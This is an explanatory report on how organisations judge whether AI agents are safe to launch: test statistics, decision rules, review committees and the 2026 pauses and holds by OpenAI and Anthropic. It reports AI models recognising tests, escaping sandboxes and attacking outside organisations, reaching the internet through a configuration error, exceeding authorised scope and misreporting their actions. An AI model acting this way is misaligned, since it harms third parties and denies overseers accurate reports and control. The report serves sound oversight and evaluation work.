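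In tests against skilled attackers, Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts as one trial if each attempt is based on the result of the last. If five experts each make 100 such attempts and all fail, the retailer has five clean trials, and the exact upper bound on the success rate of such experts is 45%. A few failed attacks can still be strong evidence of safety if attacks of that kind usually break unsafe systems and rarely break safe ones. Kaur calculates that if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, its failure is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean results on a benchmark for a rare harm. Testers can measure those percentages only by trying the same campaign on systems they already know to be unsafe or safe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such results.

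How much a clean record proves also depends on whether an attacker keeps their progress after a failed attempt. Suppose a fraud has four stages and each attempt at a stage has a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the start, the chance of completing the fraud within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If the fraudster keeps their progress, the chance is about 1.8%.

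*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. In one example, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. This record supports a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but within only 10 attempts if progress is kept. The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success at each stage is never higher in use than in the test, which the test can't establish. The retailer could take the simple precaution of closing a conversation after a failed identity check and making the customer start again, so that the same test record would support a stronger claim.

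### Models that recognise tests

More trials don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even 30,000 clean trials would then show only that the model rarely fails in tests, and it could fail much more often in use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. Across six groups of conventional tests, it correctly classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of records from real use and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so the replays passed for real use about as often as the real records did.

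A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily consider, while working, whether it is being tested. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained references to being tested for alignment in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use and none in the coding and mathematics tests.

The 43% figure from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests the problem persists in newer models. GPT-6 Astra's 9.6% rate in simulated coding tasks is notable because OpenAI built those tasks from real work, so they should have looked real. To interpret the 9.6%, an approver would also need to know how often Astra suspects it is being tested during real work. GPT-5.2 mistook about one real conversation in 20 for a test, partly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

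### Changes after testing

A clean record, like an approval, covers only the version that the team tested, and even small changes can affect performance. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded agents' instructions without changing their meaning, many models did worse.

Failure rates can also change without a new model. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during this period, which may explain part of the variation. A rate measured in the first week may therefore be out of date a month later.

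Repeating the whole test after every change is expensive, and comparing two versions takes more trials than setting a bound for one. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to bound a failure rate at 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,700 trials of each version. It can often use fewer by running both versions on the same cases and looking only at those where the results differ, a method that *Physical AI* recommends for comparing robots. If the two versions disagree on a dozen of the retailer's past claims, an experienced employee can read those claims in under half an hour.

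## How evidence becomes a verdict

Two committees can read the same test results and reach opposite verdicts because they combine the results differently. Suppose the retailer scores its refund agent out of 100 on four criteria. The agent gets 98 for correct decisions, 95 for clear explanations and 90 for expected savings, but only 40 for privacy, because testers twice got it to reveal another customer's address.

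| Decision rule | How it works | Verdict on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | One chosen measure must reach a level set in advance, here 95 for correct decisions | Launch |
| Weighted score | The average of all the scores must reach a pass mark, here 80 | Launch, with 80.75 |
| Mandatory conditions | The agent must meet every condition on a list, one of which is that it never discloses another customer's data | Hold |
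| Safety case judged as a whole | Reviewers decide whether an argument and its evidence show that the agent is safe enough for a stated use | Hold, or launch without access to addresses |

A fixed threshold is easy to check, and executives can't quietly move it after seeing the results. But a decision based on it leaves out whatever wasn't measured, and nearly identical agents get different verdicts if they fall on opposite sides of the line.

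A weighted score takes in more evidence, but it lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. It is reasonable to trade explanations against savings, but not to let either make up for weak privacy. Whoever sets the weights after seeing the scores also effectively chooses the verdict. For example, if the retailer counts privacy twice, the agent's average drops to 72.6 and it fails.

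Mandatory conditions prevent this kind of offsetting, but they also cause more fit agents to be held back by mistake. A fit agent with a 98% chance of passing each of ten independent checks has only an 82% chance of passing them all. A committee should therefore keep the list of conditions short and reserve it for faults that no benefit would outweigh.

### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, combines a weighted score with mandatory conditions. His ProofAgent Index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions:

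- Evaluation: how the agent behaves in tests, including hostile ones.
- Context: the quality of its instructions, reference material, tools and guardrails.
- Compliance: evidence that it meets the applicable laws and policies.
- Governance: whether the organisation has an owner, monitoring and a way to withdraw the agent.

The index combines the four scores using a geometric mean, which, with equal weights, is the fourth root of their product. A low score reduces the geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. The retailer's four scores have a geometric mean of 76, below their ordinary average of 80.75.

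Bousetouane then applies "hard blocks" for faults such as a critical safety failure, a breach of tool limits or missing compliance evidence. In his trial, an agent needed a score of 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready", and a hard block capped the score at 64. The software reports the score with and without the cap, so a team can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

The trial covered 12 set-ups, one for each combination of three models, two industries (healthcare and finance) and a weak or full context. Bousetouane calculated each set-up's score from 25 test turns, then gave it a ten-turn exam with different traps. Eight set-ups failed and four passed. He reports an AUC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen failing set-up had roughly a 98% chance of having a lower score than a randomly chosen passing one.

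The published scores give little support to the index's design. The cap never changed a score, because all six blocked set-ups were already below 57. Two set-ups that failed the exam were rated "ready with caveats", with scores of 70 and 80. The one that scored 80 had only 52 for Evaluation but more than 90 on every other dimension, so good documentation and controls offset poor behaviour. A set-up that passed the exam also scored 80.

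The Evaluation score alone would have done better. Failing set-ups scored at most 52.04 on it, while passing ones scored at least 96. Bousetouane gives its AUC as 0.80, but his table implies a perfect 1.0. A mandatory minimum of 60 for Evaluation would have stopped all eight failures, although such a threshold is easy to find after seeing 12 results.

A larger test of 10,000 turns, also full of traps, better supports Bousetouane's claim that an agent's context matters. The defect rate was 66% with the weak context and 18% with the full one. With the full context, the smallest model still had defects in 52% of turns, while the other two had them in fewer than 1%. The full context improved the instructions, tools and guardrails together, so the test can't show which of them helped. Bousetouane discloses that he is affiliated with the companies that develop the index and its software. Nobody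 has yet shown that the index predicts failures in real use.

### Judging a safety case

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable models and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. It does not cover companies that build products on those models, so a deployer would have to write its own case.

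A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. The retailer might claim that its agent will not cause unacceptable losses, because no single refund can exceed $100, staff will notice a surge in wrongful payments within a week, and the agent can't open other customers' records. It would support the first of these smaller claims with the payment system's settings and the second with a rehearsal. The leaked addresses refute the third, so the case fails until the engineers fix the access controls or remove the agent's access to addresses. A reviewer can also challenge the argument's structure, for example because it omits customers who are wrongly refused refunds.

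A safety case suits new systems because the author can use any relevant evidence. But a skilful author can make weak evidence sound convincing, and reviewers have no pass mark to judge it against. OpenAI acknowledges in its September 2026 guidelines for training that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in AI's abilities brings new complexity.

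OpenAI tries to counter one-sided arguments by appointing a critic. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, someone other than the case's author looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a "dissent report". The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. OpenAI's safety advisers have less power over a release, on which they can only make recommendations.

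The guidelines also contain mandatory conditions. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. So a safety case can still be challenged after approval. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

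A dissent report is less reliable when its author cannot freely criticise colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from the company has left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if the fear is real, a dissent report with no serious objections would be weak evidence that none exist.

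### How many reviewers must agree

Giving every reviewer a veto is one of several ways to combine their opinions. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse a committee of n people who share the same goals but sometimes misjudge a project. Each votes yes or no, and the project goes ahead if at least k vote yes. If each member independently approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the committee approves it with probability

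h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Suppose each of three reviewers approves an unfit agent 30% of the time and a fit one 80% of the time. If all three must approve, an unfit agent passes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The last column of the table assumes that half of all proposed agents are fit.

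| Approvals needed | Unfit agents that pass | Fit agents that pass | Share of launched agents that are unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 51.2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 89.6% | 19% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 99.2% | 40% |

Unanimity prevents most false passes but holds back nearly half of the fit agents. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the best rule maximises h(fit) − β × h(unfit), where β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁). Here α is the share of proposals that are fit, z₁ is the gain from launching a fit agent, and z₂ is the loss from launching an unfit one.

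With these three reviewers, a majority is best if β is between about 0.22 and 2, and unanimity is best above that. If half of the proposals are fit, the organisation should require unanimity once an unfit launch would lose more than about twice what a fit one would gain. If the loss would be more than 19 times the gain, the organisation would do better to refuse every agent, even those approved unanimously, until it has more or better reviewers.

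Extra reviewers can make a committee less strict. If the retailer adds a fourth reviewer but still requires only two approvals, the share of unfit agents that pass rises from 21.6% to 34.8%. Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

Reviewers can also work in sequence, with each seeing only the agents that the previous one approved. This gives the same results as requiring unanimity but takes fewer reviews. With equal numbers of fit and unfit agents, the three reviewers would carry out an average of 1.9 reviews per agent instead of three. However, a fit agent has to wait for each reviewer in turn.

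These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three read the same file and make the same errors, they approve the same unfit agents. The calculation becomes 0.3 × 1 × 1, and 30% of unfit agents pass under every rule. If the reviewers share their errors half the time and judge independently otherwise, 16% still pass under unanimity. Adding reviewers also won't reveal a privacy fault that nobody tested for, because the file won't mention it.

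Discussion can create shared errors too. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) warns that people who exchange information may contaminate one another's judgement, and that they have biases that neither they nor others notice. A committee can reduce the contamination by having members write down their verdicts before they meet. It can also have one reviewer read the raw test records or run new tests, so that not everyone relies on the team's summary.

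The retailer's four department heads use different evidence, so some flaws may be recognisable to only one of them. If only the head of security could recognise a certain security flaw, the other three would judge the agent as if it were fit. It would pass with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 15%. If all four could recognise the flaw, the figure would be 0.8%. Four approvals may therefore include only one real check on a given fault, and adding a second security reviewer could help more than adding another department.

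### When more testing is worth the wait

A committee that is unsure can ask for more testing, which may reveal a flaw but delays the benefits of a launch. Let q be the probability that the agent has a serious flaw, s the chance that further testing finds it, L the loss if it goes unnoticed and B the cost of each month's delay. On average, the testing saves q × s × L. Leaving aside false holds, a delay of t months pays if

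qsL > Bt.

Suppose q is 10%, s is 50%, L is $5 million and B is $100,000 a month. The expected saving is $250,000, so the testing is worthwhile if it takes less than 2.5 months.

Longer testing is more likely to find a flaw. Suppose each month of testing has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. The first month is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $150,000, which exceeds the $100,000 cost of delay. If the first month's testing finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to about 7.2%, and a second month is worth $108,000. If the second month's testing also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5.2% and a third month would be worth only $77,000, so the committee should launch unless it can find a better test.

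False holds can change whether it is worth delaying a launch for more tests. Suppose the extra tests in the original example wrongly fail one fit agent in ten. If each mistake leads to a month of investigation costing $100,000, the average cost is 0.9 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $9,000, and the limit on worthwhile delay changes only slightly, to 2.4 months. If the retailer instead abandons an agent worth $3 million, the average cost is $270,000, which is more than the testing saves, so no delay is worthwhile.

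The committee often doesn't know L, but it can use the formula to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a delay. With the original values of q, s and B, a three-month delay is justified if L exceeds $6 million. The committee may find it easier to judge whether a loss could plausibly be that large than to estimate it exactly.

A single "most likely" figure is misleading when losses vary widely. Suppose a flaw would cost $1 million in nine cases out of ten and $100 million in the tenth. Using the most likely loss, the committee would wait for up to half a month. The average loss is $10.9 million, which justifies waiting almost five and a half months. Nearly all of the case for waiting comes from the rare outcome, which the committee probably knows least about.

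The formula's result also depends on whose losses count. If customers would bear $4 million of a $5 million loss, a retailer that counts only its own share would accept a delay of half a month instead of two and a half months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives about inadequate security, but the executives wanted testing to move quickly so that models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations, which had no say in the schedule. A committee can correct for this by counting outsiders' losses in full, even if the organisation would not have to pay for them.

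For the largest harms, the calculation depends almost entirely on a guess about q. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If L is $200 billion and s is 50%, testing is worth $100,000 when q is one in a million and $10 million when q is one in 10,000. A committee can't tell from a clean test record which of those probabilities is right. It also can't use a dollar figure to decide whether an organisation may expose people to a risk of death without their consent. In such cases it makes more sense to require specific safeguards as a condition of launch than to weigh the danger against the monthly cost of delay.

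### How Waymo approves a driverless release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published an unusually detailed account of how it reaches a verdict from mixed evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 criteria that the company uses to approve each new version of its driving system. Each version must meet the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which accepts that some risk will remain. Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has no agreed way to show that a system is ready.

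Six of Waymo's twelve criteria concern driving. Waymo tests whether the system avoids collisions that other road users might cause, and compares it with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. It also predicts the system's collisions per million miles and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers. The remaining driving criteria cover compliance with traffic rules, stops that obstruct traffic, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. The other six criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its requirements, the handling of reported bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring on the road.

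Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a verdict, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them when a release falls short.

Waymo's leaders judge the criteria together rather than adding them up because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such varied risks into one reliable number. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing measure seldom settles the verdict, but a single event can block a release and has done so. The process most resembles a safety case judged as a whole, with fixed targets as part of the evidence.

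A separate team, led by certified safety experts, documents and challenges this process in a safety case. The people who own the methods check the description for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This arrangement reduces the risk of shared errors, although everyone involved works for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets and don't report how many releases the board has refused, so outsiders can't judge how strict the board is.

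The board decides whether and how to launch. It can exclude conditions in which the system is less proven, such as dense fog. It can also introduce the new version gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. After launch, Waymo checks whether performance matches the predictions behind the approval, and it can suspend all or part of the service.

Much of this would work for a software agent. The retailer could agree its targets before testing, have someone outside the project approve them, and compare the agent with its employees, whose error rate it can measure from past claims. The equivalent of a mileage cap could be starting with 2,000 claims a month rather than 20,000. The retailer could also leave out international orders, as Waymo might leave out fog. It could write down the error rate it expects and check that forecast after a month.

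The mileage cap needs the most care when applied to agents. It limits risk because a car can do only so much harm in one mile. The most harm an agent can do in one action depends on its permissions, and a single payment with no upper limit could cost more than a thousand refunds capped at $100 each. A deployer therefore has to limit the harm each action can do before a limit on the number of actions offers much protection.

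An agent's wrong decisions are also harder to detect than collisions. A customer who receives a plausible but mistaken refusal may never complain, so the retailer would have to check a sample of refusals to learn the agent's true error rate. Waymo also decides when to change its own driving system, whereas a deployer may depend on a model that another company can update or retire. The retailer would therefore want a contract that fixes the model version.

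## Delays, limited releases, cancellations and withdrawals

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several decisions to hold back models or stop work on them. News reports called most of these "pauses" or "delays", although the companies were stopping different things. A pause in training does not affect products already on sale, and a developer may withhold a model from the public while its staff use it every day.

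| Decision | Reason the company gave | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | A leap in hacking ability | General access | About two months, until a model of the same class went on general release |
| OpenAI's first training pause (July and August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach Critical | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with some work paused for longer |
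| Anthropic's training pause (summer) | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause (25 September) | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Four weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Worse conduct than its predecessor in two tests | Release | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |
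| Anthropic delays its next generation of models (30 November) | Time to improve security and alignment | Pretraining, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic pauses general releases (announced 30 November) | Misuse detectors below standard | General release of new frontier models | Until the detectors improve |

An outsider can check whether a model has come out, but usually has to take the company's word that it stopped a training run.

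### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because attackers need exploits. The case for the programme's benefits is weaker, because defenders mostly need to find flaws before anyone else does.

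On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now limiting what people could use the model for instead of who could use it.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic announced the model in April and launched it two months later, in June, so he was presumably counting from before the announcement, when Anthropic already had the model.

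A head start for selected organisations loses its value as other developers catch up. It helps only if those organisations repair their software before attackers get a comparable model, so the number of repairs is a better measure of success than the length of the delay.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first pause consisted of several separate pauses. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning affected models meant for release, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release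 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also slowed work on Astra on 7 August and voluntarily told the White House.

OpenAI was inconsistent about its reasons for the changes. In its published account, it named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind them. But Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements could be true if OpenAI had already planned the safeguards and the incident made them urgent. By OpenAI's own account, at least the first stop was a direct reaction to the incident.

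The second pause began on 25 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month. OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research networks only weeks earlier, so the first round of fixes was evidently incomplete. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, but those incidents dated from the summer.

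OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Before resuming, it had its strongest models attack the new training environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings justify the pause better than the company's statement of confidence does, because a model in training might have used any of those routes. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with internet access barred during frontier training.

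Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed the pause around the start of September. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Judging by these dates, Anthropic's own pause was probably under way or had only recently ended when Axios published.

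*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would leave less of these decisions to each company. Under that scheme, a developer pauses certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after reaching set safety thresholds. In 2026, each company decided alone, and incidents triggered the pauses as much as test results did. People outside OpenAI also cannot check whether it has met its threshold of being "confident".

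### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, attributes the decision to two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

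The two faults are worse together. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont. A persistent agent finishes more work because it keeps trying when something blocks it, but the obstacle may be a rule. If the retailer's refund agent met its $100 limit and looked for another way to pay $270, an employee could correct it if it reported this honestly, but would not know to do so if it misreported what it had done.

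Describing GPT-6.1 as "worse than its predecessor" doesn't show how badly it behaved. GPT-6 Astra had no recorded violations in OpenAI's test with off-limits targets, so even a handful by GPT-6.1 in a similar test would have counted as a decline. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

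OpenAI does not hold back every model that has got worse in some respect. It had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, although the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI may consider worse behaviour more serious than a reduced ability to monitor behaviour. Circumstances had also changed by the end of September, when OpenAI had just paused training and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Safety concerns and public pressure favoured the same decision, so the episode can't show what OpenAI would have done if they had conflicted.

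News outlets disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, but for customers the effect was a delay until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", or deception about whatever is blocking a task, which is close to the second of GPT-6.1's faults. By releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI indicated that the model had met the standard GPT-6.1 missed.

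A better score on the same tests would be only partial evidence of a repair. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. The retailer similarly needs fresh claims after its engineers fix a fault. OpenAI could check whether an improvement holds by giving GPT-6.2 new tasks in which the only quick way to finish is to exceed its authority, then comparing the model's report with the log of its actions.

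### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November Anthropic announced several restrictions in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

The six-week delay moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next generation of models from November to January, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic intends to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. In the summer's pauses,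 by contrast, the companies were reacting to something that had already happened.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones.

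Some coverage conflated the release pause with the pretraining delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, combined with limits on its use by staff. Constantin and Lotz both tie the six weeks to pretraining, which happens long before release. For a deployer planning for the new year, the release pause could affect the next model it hopes to use, whereas the pretraining delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet.

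Anthropic will review the delay in January and extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. It has not tied the decision to a published measure, and Axios reported in August that in February the company had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that number means little unless we know how serious they were. Its decision to move more than 100 further technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards is easier to interpret, because those people could otherwise have been making models more capable.

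### Companies that changed course after launch

In the best-known reversal by a deployer, the Swedish payments company Klarna kept its agent in use, though the case is often described as a withdrawal. Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it estimated was the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns and disputes as well as questions. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

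Klarna kept the assistant running but changed how much it relied on it and what it offered customers the assistant couldn't help. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the supposed reversal. This figure and the earlier one are Klarna's own estimates, and the company has reason to make them large because it promotes its efficiency to investors.

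Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed a staffing decision. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank cancelled the cuts in August and apologised. It admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank did not present the reversal as a withdrawal of the bot.

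The union's account shows that the bank needed evidence about staff workload. A bot may answer thousands of calls without reducing that workload if total calls rise or customers ring back because the bot didn't help. The bank could have compared workload before and after the launch, over a period long enough to include busy weeks, and postponed any decision on jobs until it had the results.

Earlier systems provide clearer cases of withdrawal. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering, developed with IBM, at more than 100 restaurants. Customers had posted videos of wrong orders. The company said it still expected to use voice ordering in its restaurants. The same year the delivery company DPD disabled the AI part of its customer service chatbot after it swore at a customer and criticised the company, which DPD blamed on a system update. The chatbot was not fully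 an agent, but the episode shows why an organisation should be able to restore an earlier version quickly after a change.

### What cancellation figures measure

Surveys offer a broader view than individual cases, but few count the agents that companies withdrew. The figure commentators cite most is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that organisations would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away. The forecast also combines economic and safety reasons in one total, so even an accurate forecast would not show which mattered more.

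In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before wide use. The survey seems to offer only limited support for Gartner's forecast, because S&P collected its data before Gartner published the forecast and asked about all kinds of AI, not only agents. The 42% is also a share of companies, whereas Gartner's 40% is a share of projects.

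More recent surveys of agents measure other things. VentureBeat's June 2026 survey did not establish how many companies withdrew agents that had passed their tests and then failed a customer. Many of the companies were moving to let changes to low-risk agents go live without human approval, which suggests they were expanding their use of agents more than pulling back. Agents have become much more capable since Gartner made its forecast. This should reduce cancellations for poor performance, but not cancellations of projects that nobody needed.

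Even if Gartner is right, a 40% failure rate would not be unusual, since Cooper cites a rate of three in four for new products in general. Some of the cancellations may also show that gates are working. To judge whether agents do worse than other projects, one would need to know when each cancellation happened and what it cost, because ending a trial after a month is very different from switching off a live service that customers depend on.

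In publicly reported cases, organisations that deploy AI have reversed course more often over poor performance, cost or misjudged demand than over safety. Klarna did so over quality, Commonwealth Bank over workload and McDonald's after complaints about accuracy. By contrast, every decision by an AI developer in the table above concerned security, misuse or the model's behaviour.

This contrast partly reflects what each kind of organisation chooses to announce. A developer that holds back a model for safety can appear responsible, while one that drops a model because it is mediocre has no reason to mention it. If a bank's head of security rejects an agent before launch, customers never hear of it. Zapier's survey suggests most companies have had such rejections. Performance failures after launch are the hardest to hide, because customers notice them. The record therefore contains more evidence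 about why deployers reverse a launch than about why they refuse one.

### How a limited release works

A limited release lets an organisation learn from real use while limiting any damage. The retailer could apply five restrictions to its refund agent, in addition to the permissions it has already set.

| Restriction | Setting in the first month | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers with at least a year of purchases | They commit less fraud than others, so the results look too good |
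| Size of each action | $100 a refund | Many small frauds |
| Total of all actions | $4,000 a day | Honest customers wait once the limit is reached |
| Irreversible steps | Each refund leaves the account after 24 hours, and staff can cancel it until then | Nobody checks the queue |
| Volume | 2,000 claims, rising to 6,000 in the second month and 20,000 in the third | Faults that appear only in busy seasons |

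The daily limit on total refunds caps the loss if a fraudster finds a wording that always works. If the fraudster submitted 5,000 claims overnight, the retailer could lose $500,000 before anyone arrived at work with only the $100 limit on each refund, but at most $4,000 with the daily limit. If the average refund is $40, the agent would normally pay out about $2,700 a day in the first month, so ordinary claims would seldom reach the daily limit. The retailer would have to raise that limit as volume grows, and the four department heads should approve each increase because it changes the agent's authority.

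A waiting period before an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it, and often takes less work than approving each action. If an AI agent's refunds are held for a day, an employee can scan them together for odd patterns that someone approving them individually would miss, such as 30 payments to new accounts at the same address. However, every honest customer also waits an extra day.

Restricting who can use an agent makes a launch safer but its results less informative. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could defend their own systems, so a trial without incidents among them would reveal little about what hostile users might do. Similarly, a trial with only the retailer's loyal customers would reveal little about other customers, so the retailer should add a small random group of them before opening the agent to everyone.

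The size of the first stage also limits what the retailer can conclude from it. If the agent handles 2,000 claims without disclosing anyone's address, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of disclosures. At full volume, that rate would still allow 30 disclosures a month. A first month without disclosures can justify moving to 6,000 claims, but only if the same safeguards stay in place.

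### Setting the triggers for withdrawal

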